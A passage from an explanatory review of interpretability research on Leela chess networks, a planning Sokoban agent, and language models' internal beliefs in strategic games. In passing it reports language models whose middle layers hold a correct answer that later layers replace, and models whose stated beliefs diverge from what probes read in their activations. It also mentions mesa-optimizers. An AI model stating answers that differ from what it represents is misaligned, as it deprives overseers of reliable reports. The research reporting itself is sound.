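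These steps are far too small to explain a rise of 62 points in one move and a fall of 35 in the other. If the network prefers to move its queen once the queen seems unprotected, as one of the steps suggests, the network should also favor taking on d7 more. Weakening the queen-exchange feature did raise that move by 2.0 points, but removing the pawn feature cut it from 26.1% to 0.3%. The experiments therefore show that information about the g2 pawn steers the network away from the mate, but they don't show why.

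The position is also unusual because BT4 finds the right move in 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, so a position where it prefers another move may involve a computation it seldom relies on. Lin and colleagues add four shorter examples. One is a mate in two that starts with a knight sacrifice on g6 and ends with a rook on h4, like the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues. BT4's pathway for the sacrifice includes features for the rook's attack from h4, an attention feature that carries information back to g6, and the enemy pawn's control of g6. By contrast, patching in the older T82 network gave little sign that the opponent's reply matters in its own right. The shorter examples lack the detailed interventions of the main one.

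### Do rival moves share a pathway?

Lin and colleagues also compared pathways across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and divided the number of shared features by the total number of distinct features. If the two sets share 13 features, the overlap is 13 / 187, or about 7%.

| Positions | Average overlap | Roughly how many of 100 features are shared |
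|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move ahead by more than 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top moves within 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

They conclude that the network evaluates its candidate moves largely in parallel. In positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature from one move's pathway changed later features in that pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

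The low overlap could partly be an artefact. If the top move is more than 80 percentage points ahead, the other move's probability is at most 10%. Lin and colleagues prefer to trace moves above 25% because noise affects less likely ones more, so some of the second move's 100 features may be there by chance. The measure also counts two features as different even if they do the same job, as the three bishop features apparently do. Two moves could therefore rely on much the same information and still have little overlap.

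### Would random features do as well?

Even a carefully traced pathway is incomplete. Some features are active so widely that nobody can say what they mean, and Lin and colleagues found that language models couldn't reliably describe features either. The transcoders and attention features also reproduce the network's computation imperfectly, explaining more than 60% of the variance in every layer, with the attention features doing worse in the middle of the network. The computation they miss still influences the move, because the interventions run in the original network, but it can't appear in the pathway.

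More basically, the features may not belong to the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so autoencoders may also miss features that represent rare chess tactics.

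Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near random values. The best of these baselines scored nearly as well as the ordinary autoencoders on how well a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and how well single features detected concepts (0.69 against 0.72). The best baseline scored 0.73 on changing a chosen fact without disturbing others, and the ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72.

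Saying that the baselines match the trained autoencoders slightly overstates these results. The scores for detection and editing come from different baselines, and the trained autoencoders were significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons on those measures. Completely fixed random directions did clearly worse at editing, scoring about 0.55. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than a judgment of the method, and they didn't test transcoders. TopK's advantage on artificial data disappeared on real activations, so Lin and colleagues' use of the same rule offers little reassurance.

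The players' ratings don't answer the question for chess, because they compare transcoder features with neurons, not with features from a partly random transcoder. The written rules don't answer it either, because a search through nearly half a million features should turn up some that fit simple rules by chance. Training a partly random transcoder on BT4 and running the same checks on its features would provide a baseline for judging these results. The interventions are stronger evidence because they measure the original network's response. They show that certain directions affect the move, but the network may not use those directions as separate units.

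Better benchmarks would help, but the existing ones have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from the standard test suite for autoencoders trained on language models. Two of them often gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. When he compared autoencoders that differed in only one setting, the measures ranked them almost independently. The most reliable measure used 113 sets of labelled data instead of the usual five, but it also did poorly at distinguishing similar autoencoders.

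Chess makes this kind of testing easier because a program can label any number of positions with forks, pins and pieces on particular squares. But a program can only label concepts that people have already defined, and sparse features are attractive mainly because they might reveal others. Researchers can still test an unnamed feature by predicting how changing it should affect the network's moves in new positions, then checking whether it does.

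## Reading a whole plan: the Sokoban agent

The look-ahead experiments on Leela concern single future moves on a few squares. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, researchers have read whole routes from an agent's activations, changed those routes, and traced much of the computation that produces them. This agent uses no search outside its network, so explaining the network's output also explains the move played.

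### An agent without a model of the game

Each level is an 8 × 8 grid inside an outer wall and contains more walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by stepping into it. It earns 10 points for finishing the level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for each box it takes off a target and 0.1 for every step.

Guez and colleagues published the network's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. The network has three layers of 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of activations, with one activation for each square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines activations from that square and its neighbours, using small blocks of weights called kernels that are the same everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move, feeding the third layer's output back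 into the first, so each move follows nine layers of computation. The network is also recurrent, so it keeps its activations from one move to the next and can carry a plan forward instead of starting again.

Training was model-free, meaning that nobody gave the network the rules of Sokoban or a component for predicting the next board. Training only raised the probability of moves that led to more reward. MuZero, by contrast, learns an explicit model of its game and runs Monte Carlo tree search on it. The Sokoban network could still learn something that works like a model, but researchers can't tell from its design where to look for one.

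Two research groups trained their own agents of this kind. As with the Leela networks T82 and BT4, a part's number in one doesn't identify the same part in the other.

### Why the agent walks in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to its starting square without touching a box. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) argue that this pacing gives the network time to compute before it makes a push it can't undo. Six extra steps reduce the score by only 0.6 points, compared with the 10 points earned for finishing.

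Their first evidence is that thinking time helps. When they showed the network the opening position six extra times before letting it move, it solved 4.7 percentage points more of the medium-difficulty levels. When it failed a level that it could solve with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The extra time also removed about 75% of the loops that normally occur in the first five steps. In another test, the researchers made the agent stand still when it was about to start a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, so evidently the time mattered rather than the movement.

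The researchers also used probes to read the agent's planned box movements, and compared steps inside loops with steps at the same point of other episodes. At the start of a loop, the plan predicted the agent's later behaviour with an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% in the other episodes. During the loop, the score rose by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37. So the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster than usual while the agent paces.

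Finally, they trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent looping or standing still stayed about the same. Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the pacing deliberate but accept that some loops may be accidents. The agent also circles until time runs out once a level becomes unsolvable, so an observer who sees only the loop can't tell whether the agent is still working on the puzzle.

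### Three conditions for planning

Thinking time could help an agent for other reasons, so it doesn't establish that the agent plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions and set three conditions for planning:

1. The agent forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
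3. The plans influence what it does.

Older definitions also required an explicit model of the environment, which would have ruled this agent out. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way.

For the first condition, the researchers looked for two concepts on every square of the board. One is how the agent will next enter the square: up, down, left, right or never. The other is which way the next box to leave the square will go, with the same five options. Both concern the future, so the researchers could label the positions in an episode only after the agent had finished it.

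The researchers fitted linear probes to the activations on one square at a time. With 32 activations and five options, such a probe has only 160 weights. Since most squares are "never", they averaged the F1 scores for the five options instead of using accuracy, so a probe that always predicted "never" would score at most 0.2.

The probes fitted to the activations did far better in all three layers than those fitted to the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped the raw-board probes a lot but hardly helped the activation probes. This suggests that the network already stores the relevant information about a square's future at that square. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted similar probes to their own agent on the hardest levels and got F1 scores of 86.4% for boxes and 72.3% for the agent's own movement. The box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps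 in advance.

### How the plan changes before the agent moves

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths are incomplete early in an episode. They grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once, until they meet.

The plans also change when a route won't work. In one level, the first plan pushed a box down a short corridor to a target. That push would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few passes through the network, the plan switched to a longer route. In another level, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. The other box's path then moved to a different target.

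Bush and colleagues take these revisions as evidence for the second condition. The revisions are striking, but the researchers picked them from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, and they don't report how often the agent corrects a bad plan. In their examples, the plan went around a wall added across its route, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels.

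A more systematic test used levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and another pair at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. If a path has to grow backward from the far end before the agent can avoid this mistake, longer corridors should require more thinking time, and they did. The agent solved at least half of the levels immediately when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra thinking steps to solve at least half at length 14. A rule such as "don't push a box into the mouth of a corridor" wouldn't explain why the length matters.

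The agent formed paths from boxes to targets even on boards from which Bush and colleagues had removed the agent itself. On some of these boards the plan later vanished, and they have no explanation for why.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added the direction for the appropriate movement. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

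| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path, probe directions | Box's path, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's path had a standard deviation of more than 30 points across sets. Any disturbance on the short route may be enough to divert the agent from it. The clearest result for boxes is in layer 3, where the random directions almost never worked.

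Another experiment is harder to attribute to disturbance, because it improved the agent's performance, and damage to a network rarely does that. Without extra thinking time, the agent solved none of 200 levels with the corridor trap. Adding a direction that marked the corridor's entrance as a square the agent would later walk through let it solve levels it otherwise failed.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on ordinary hard levels and got weaker results. Changing a box's planned direction altered the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when success with any one of the three other directions was enough. For the agent's own planned direction, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. Many of the failures with boxes occurred where the new push would have trapped the box, so the network seems not to act on some bad plans. The agent's planned direction may affect its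 actions only when it isn't pushing a box. That would explain why changing this direction worked so well in the levels built by Bush and colleagues, where the agent first chooses between two paths to walk.

### Where the network stores a route

A probe adds up many activations, so it can show that a plan is present without identifying which parts of the network hold it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, revised 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the agent from the 2024 study by hand. They could interpret many of the channels without a probe. For instance, one channel is strongly active on the squares from which a box will be pushed down.

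They classify 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Of these, 20 are for the movement of boxes, 10 are for the movement of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent; eight hold the next action; and 21 have no label.

Each direction has several channels, partly because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Short-term channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels hold moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If a push to the right is due on a square before a downward push, the downward push stays in a long-term channel until the push to the right is over, then moves into a short-term channel.

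The kernels between these channels build the plan. Some detect boxes and targets and start short pieces of path beside them. Others extend a piece by one square in the direction of its channel, either forward from a box or backward from a target. The kernels that start a turn are weaker, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it. Walls produce negative values, and the extension kernels carry these back along the path, which erases it. Where two directions are active on one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.

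### Following one plan

This invented level has a single box. A is the agent, B the box, T the target and # a wall. In the two plans, > means the box will leave the square to the right, v means it will leave downward, and * means both directions are active.

```
      Start            Early plan         Final plan

    a b c d e          a b c d e          a b c d e
4   . . . . .      4   . . . . .      4   . . . . .
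3   A B . # #      3   . * > # #      3   . v . # #
2   . . # # #      2   . v # # #      2   . v # # #
1   . . . . T      1   . . > > T      1   . > > > T
```

The target is down and to the right, and the agent could push the box right immediately. That would lose the level, because a box on c3 has walls to its right and below it, so the agent could never push it out.

In a simplified version of the network's computation, the plan develops like this:

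1. The channels for "right" and "down" both become active on b3, where the box is. "Right" also becomes active on d1, because a box pushed right from there lands on the target.
2. The pieces grow. "Right" spreads forward to c3, "down" spreads to b2, and the piece that began at the target spreads backward to c1.
3. The wall on d3 puts a negative value into the "right" channel. The extension kernels carry it back to c3 and then to b3.
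4. "Down" is now stronger than "right" on b3 and suppresses it. The piece from the target reaches b1, where it meets the one from the box.

The box's route is now down twice and right three times. To push the box down, the agent has to stand above it, so the network copies the downward pushes into the agent's channels one square higher. Other kernels extend the agent's path from there back to a3. Separate channels then pick out the next action, which is to move up to a4.

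Someone watching would see the agent step away from both the box and the target. It plans to go around the box and push it down, because the route to the right ends at a wall. A good human player might give the same explanation, but each part of this one corresponds to activations that researchers can read and change.

The network appears to favour the route that connects first. That is normally the shorter route, because paths grow by a square at a time, so an observer would probably say, wrongly, that the agent chose a route because it was short. Taufeeque and colleagues set the activations at the start of one level so that a route of length 13 and another of length 7 each had two squares missing. The agent took the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it took the short one.

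### Do the labels hold up?

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that chosen channels carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing this information from the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%. To account for the difference in group size, the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the share by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter more, but the others also contribute.

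They then changed channels according to their labels and counted how often the agent took a different action as intended:

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Box movement, by probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
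| Agent movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Agent movement, by probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The two highest scores provide little evidence about planning, since those channels hold the action just before the network outputs it. Taufeeque and colleagues also conclude that probes find a representation that predicts the agent's behaviour but doesn't cause it, because a probe gives weight to channels that only accompany the plan. The figures for the agent's movement support this. For boxes, the error margins overlap, and the probe scores are identical to those in the 2024 study, so the comparison may not use the same positions. The channels' main advantage for boxes is simplicity.

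To test the account of pruning, the researchers searched 512 levels for moments when part of a path lost more than half its activation just after the value at a neighbouring square had turned negative. When they made the negative value positive, the path survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as suppressing a competing direction. In one larger level, the same change made the network plan a route through a wall.

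### Repairing the agent on a 40 × 40 board

The agent trained only on boards of 10 × 10 squares, counting the outer wall. Its final part accepts only that size, so the researchers replaced it with probes that read the next action from the channels. The rest of the network then solved a long zigzag corridor on boards of up to 15 × 15 squares, but it failed on larger ones however much thinking time it got.

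The agent failed on large boards because activation in the path channels faded as a path grew. On a 40 × 40 board, a plan died out after 10 to 15 squares. If training had made the extension kernels only as strong as small boards required, strengthening them should help. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the channels by 1.2 did let the agent solve the 40 × 40 level and zigzags of up to 25 × 25 squares. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that at 1.4 the plan on the 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

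Even with the repair, plans fade again on much larger boards. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. The second result fits poorly with the explanation, because those kernels are supposed to account for most of the planning.

### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structure in four other networks of this design, each trained from a different random start. A program labelled the channels by how well they predicted future moves. It found similar extension kernels and 28 to 36 planning channels in each network, compared with 38 in the original. Most of the networks also showed the pattern of competing directions. The program's labels are rougher than those made by hand, but the result suggests that networks of this design reliably learn a similar structure.

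The 21 unlabelled channels also seem to carry information about the future, in a form nobody has described. When the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the board alone, the correlation averaged 0.16 for the unlabelled channels. It rose to 0.40 when they added the agent's future moves. With the same inputs, the average was 0.48 for channels that combine several directions.

Some decisions also remain unexplained. The agent may push one box partway, turn to a second and then return to the first, and the researchers can't explain how the network determines when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the agent follows, for no apparent reason. In such cases, researchers may be able to describe the route the agent chose but not why it chose that route over another.

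Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested how easily AI systems can reach such findings. They gave groups of six language-model agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. The groups had no web access. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues. They did best at finding concepts with probes and worse at explaining how plans form or changing them. They did not discover that plans grow from both ends. Two other automated research systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings.

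This is weak evidence that the findings are correct. Chung is an author of both papers, and the earlier one may be in the language models' training data, even though their web access was turned off. But the pattern matches the work of human researchers, who read the network's plans before they explained how it builds them.

### Does this deserve the name planning?

The agent comfortably meets two of the conditions in Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. It represents sequences of future moves, and changing those representations changes its behavior over many steps. Evaluation, the definition's second condition, is harder to judge. The pruning mechanism rejects routes because of where they would lead. When a path runs into a wall, it loses its activation back to the box. Kernels that shift a path by one square in the direction of a push also encode part of the push's effect. But much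 of this evaluation only establishes whether a route connects, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels track the penalty for each step.

Saying that the agent plans is also a weaker claim than saying that it searches. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues reserved "search" for a process that generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't do this. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations, and the thinking time a level required didn't match the work that A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. The later paper found competing pieces of path and a mechanism that selects the stronger one, which is closer to search. But the network compares activation strengths on a square, and nobody has shown that it scores complete plans.

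The agent plans by spreading activation across a grid. This procedure works on boards larger than any in training and with more than four boxes, so it is far more general than a list of memorised positions. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the agent as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue goals through its own internal reasoning. Their claim depends on treating the path activations as a kind of value, an interpretation with weaker support than the finding that the activations represent routes.

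The procedure also suits Sokoban unusually well. Boxes and targets are obvious places to start a path, each push affects only nearby squares, and there is no opponent. The network's channels have the same layout as the board, so the activations can represent a route at the same positions it occupies on the board. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary probe results from a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

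## When the network holds the right answer and plays another move

A plan read from a network implies a next move, so the simplest check of an internal explanation is to compare that move with the one the agent plays. The look-ahead experiments on Leela couldn't fail this check, because Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that the network solved. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments on puzzles that the same network, T82, gets wrong. In thousands of these puzzles, the network favours the correct move partway through its layers and a different move at the end.

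### Reading a move from every layer

To find such puzzles, the researchers used the logit lens, a method first applied to language models. It passes the activations from an early layer directly to the network's output stage and reads off the move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. (A logit is a score before softmax.)

In T82, each attention or feed-forward step computes an update, adds it to the activations and rescales the result:

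*h*′ = Norm(α*h* + update)

Here *h* is the list of activations for a square and α is a constant. The output stage works properly only on activations that have gone through every rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the later layers' updates to zero but keep the rescaling, then compute move scores from all 64 squares as usual. This requires no training. The tuned lens, a related method, trains an extra conversion for each layer to imitate the final output, which would hide the disagreements they were looking for.

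In normal operation, layer 9 only supplies layer 10, so a move read from layer 9 could be meaningless. To check, the researchers had the policies from different layers play one another, with 400 games for each pair. They also let them play on Lichess. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14:

| Policy read after | Elo in the tournament | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
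| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

The readings contain information about good moves. Playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, hardly changes in the middle ones, and then increases by 1,151 Elo points over the last three. The ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12. The network doesn't gradually become more certain of one move, since the probabilities are about as spread out in early layers as in late ones.

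In one puzzle that the network solves, Black must sacrifice a knight on g3 and then mate with a rook on h6. The top-ranked move at the input is a queen move, and the first few layers rank captures highest. Layers 9 and 10 rank a queen check that loses the queen highest, and layer 12 does the same for an immediate rook move to h6. The knight sacrifice leads at several layers in between, gets 49% at layer 13 and finishes with 88%. An explanation based on layer 9 or layer 12 would describe a move that the network doesn't play.

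### Correct halfway, wrong at the end

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the network's top choice at some earlier layer but not at the end. They started from the same Lichess collection as Jenner and colleagues and also kept only puzzles that a weak network finds hard. They further required T82 to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves have been played, so the network can finish the combination if someone else starts it. These filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

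In one forgotten puzzle, a rook can capture on g4 with check, giving up the rook to win more material. This move's probability is 88% at layer 10 and 61% at layer 13, but only 12% in the final output. The network instead chooses a safe rook check on f1, which leads to a roughly equal position.

Most forgotten puzzles follow this pattern. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%. In 68.3%, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the final feed-forward step displaces it.

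When each move is played on the board and the network is run again on the new position, the value estimate favours the correct move in 97.0% of the puzzles. In the puzzle position itself, the value estimate is about as pessimistic as the policy, with an average of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. It indicates a win only after the correct move, when the chance of a win rises to 75.6%.

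### Does look-ahead still work in these puzzles?

The wrong answer could mean that look-ahead failed. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on puzzles the network got wrong. They found much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the square of the player's follow-up move mattered most in the middle and late layers. In 61.6% of the puzzles, ablating the attention weight in head L12H12 that connects this square to the first move's square had a larger effect than ablating the head's other 4,095 weights combined. Probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

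This is good evidence that the mechanism is active, but it doesn't show that look-ahead produced the correct answer every time it appeared. The definition of a forgotten puzzle accepts a favourite from any earlier layer, and early layers like captures. In one mate in two that begins with a queen capture, the capture already has 62.9% after layer 0, when the network can hardly have calculated anything. (It ends with 36.0%, just behind a pawn move with 36.1%.)

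A stricter test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move was the favourite at layer 13. Removing the single weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other weights were removed. Also removing the matching weight in another head raised the share from 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because the information may take other routes, but they directly support the description "look-ahead found the answer and a later layer overrode it" for fewer than half of these puzzles.

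### A late shift towards safer moves

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it has learned a general preference for safe play. They measured this preference with Stockfish 8's formulas for king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much the layer's policy would change a concept *c* on average:

Δ*c* = Σ P(*m*) · [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(now)]

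The sum runs over all legal moves. In an invented example, a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 20 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 70% and the quiet move 30%, its preference is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = −11. If the final policy gives them 20% and 80%, its preference is +4.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. By the end of the network, the four preferences were about equal. The late layers thus correct an earlier bias towards attack, which doesn't necessarily make the final policy too cautious in ordinary positions.

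The researchers then steered the network against these preferences. For each concept and layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for that concept, and averaged this change over all squares and positions. They added or subtracted the averaged change on every square. To avoid overstating the benefit, they chose its strength using a random half of 10,000 general puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 200 different splits.

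The best intervention, which reduced the weight on opponent threats at layer 13, raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With one fixed strength for all 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously missed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, excluding those that appeared in both sets.

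### Is caution really the cause?

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned preferences for safety are a primary cause of forgotten puzzles. Several checks support this conclusion. Steering along random directions helped much less. When the selection procedure could choose among all of Stockfish's concepts, it picked one related to safety in every split. Steering at layer 2 also recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, about three-quarters of the gain in the correct move's log-odds appeared only in the final layer, as one would expect if the intervention weakened a late override.

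But puzzle solutions are mostly aggressive moves. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Pushing the network towards such moves should therefore solve more puzzles even if caution didn't cause its mistakes. The researchers tested a version of this objection by measuring how well each concept identifies captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that identified them better were also more effective for steering, but three of the four safety concepts helped more than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, only slightly exceeded the prediction, although it is the most obvious measure of caution.

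The results on the general puzzles give another reason for doubt. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those for which no layer had found the solution. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 newly solved puzzles were forgotten ones and about 240 were not. So in nearly half of the cases, steering made the network find a solution that it had not favoured at any layer, rather than restoring one that a later layer had displaced.

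Steering therefore shows that a push towards aggression is often enough to produce the correct move. To show that caution caused the original error, researchers would have to find the preference for caution in the output of the last feed-forward step, remove it, and see whether the correct move survives. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't describe precisely how the network implements this preference. Lin and colleagues proposed a similar explanation, "defensive fixation", for the missed mate on h7 in BT4, but the individual steps were again too weak to explain the whole effect. A late shift towards safety probably contributes to many of these errors, but the 71.7% doesn't measure how many it causes.

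The causal experiments also cover only one network, although the researchers found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks of different sizes. Stockfish's formulas are only a rough substitute for whatever T82 represents, and the researchers applied them just one move ahead.

### What training asked for and what search repairs

The policy is trained to copy the search, so if the search had avoided these sacrifices during training, the network would have learned to avoid them too. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and more visits than any other move in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the policy at layer 13 matched the search's visits more closely than the final policy did.

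Such positions probably never came up in training, which would otherwise have pushed the network towards the solution. The error most likely comes from a habit that works in ordinary positions but fails in these. The final layer usually helps. It raises the median probability of the correct move from 47% to 80% in solved puzzles, but lowers it from 26% to 16% in forgotten ones.

In actual play, search corrects most of these errors. The researchers ran the engine with different search budgets, using either the normal policy or the policy read from layer 13. The value estimate always came from the full network.

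| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 policy | Solved puzzles, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The normal policy gives the correct move a low probability, so it has to search 32 positions to solve about as many forgotten puzzles as the layer 13 policy solves with eight. On the solved puzzles, the normal policy scores essentially 100% at every search budget, and the layer 13 policy is clearly worse only with little or no search.

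Search can't make this correction if the value estimate is also wrong. In 49 forgotten puzzles, the training search didn't prefer the correct move. In most of these, the value estimate rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search made few visits there.

In a forgotten puzzle, Leela's policy alone rejects the right move, but with a search budget of 800 positions the engine will almost certainly play it. An explanation of a move by Leela must therefore state how much the engine searched.

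### What language models represent, state and do

Language models don't usually have a search to correct them. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a language model's middle layers contained the correct answer but later layers replaced it, for instance with one that matched false examples in the prompt. Researchers can also ask a language model what is true and compare its answer with both its activations and its actions. The poker audits in *TriEx* compared stated reasons with actions and the facts of the hand, but not with activations.

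Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, made the full comparison with three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three games in which something important is hidden:

- In a repeated matrix game, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination. The model sees the table and all past choices, but not the fixed probabilities with which its opponent chooses.
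- In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then all vote on who doesn't know it.

The researchers fitted linear probes to predict the hidden facts from middle-layer activations recorded just before the model chose its action. They call the probe's prediction the model's internal belief. They also asked the model directly for the same information.

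In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the model's statements. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers used a cruder method instead of a trained probe. Some of the gap may arise because each probe was trained on many games with known answers, while the model had no similar training in reporting. But a linear predictor fitted to the raw facts of the game did little better than chance on two of the harder questions, so the activations contain more than a copy of the prompt.

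The beliefs became less reliable as games went on. Suppose one type of opponent chooses A 80% of the time and another 40%. Seeing an A should then raise the log-odds that the opponent is the first type by ln(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds, but by too little later. The correlation between actual and correct changes fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix game, and by the third turn in the other two games. A probe result from the start of a game may therefore poorly reflect what the model represents later.

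### From a belief to an action

If a model believes that its opponent will probably choose B, it should choose the action that scores best against B. In an invented matrix game, A earns 6 points against A and 2 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 5 against B. If the opponent chooses B 70% of the time, the expected scores are:

A: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2

B: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4

B is the best response. A model that chooses A 60% of the time scores only 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 4.4 = 3.68 points on average.

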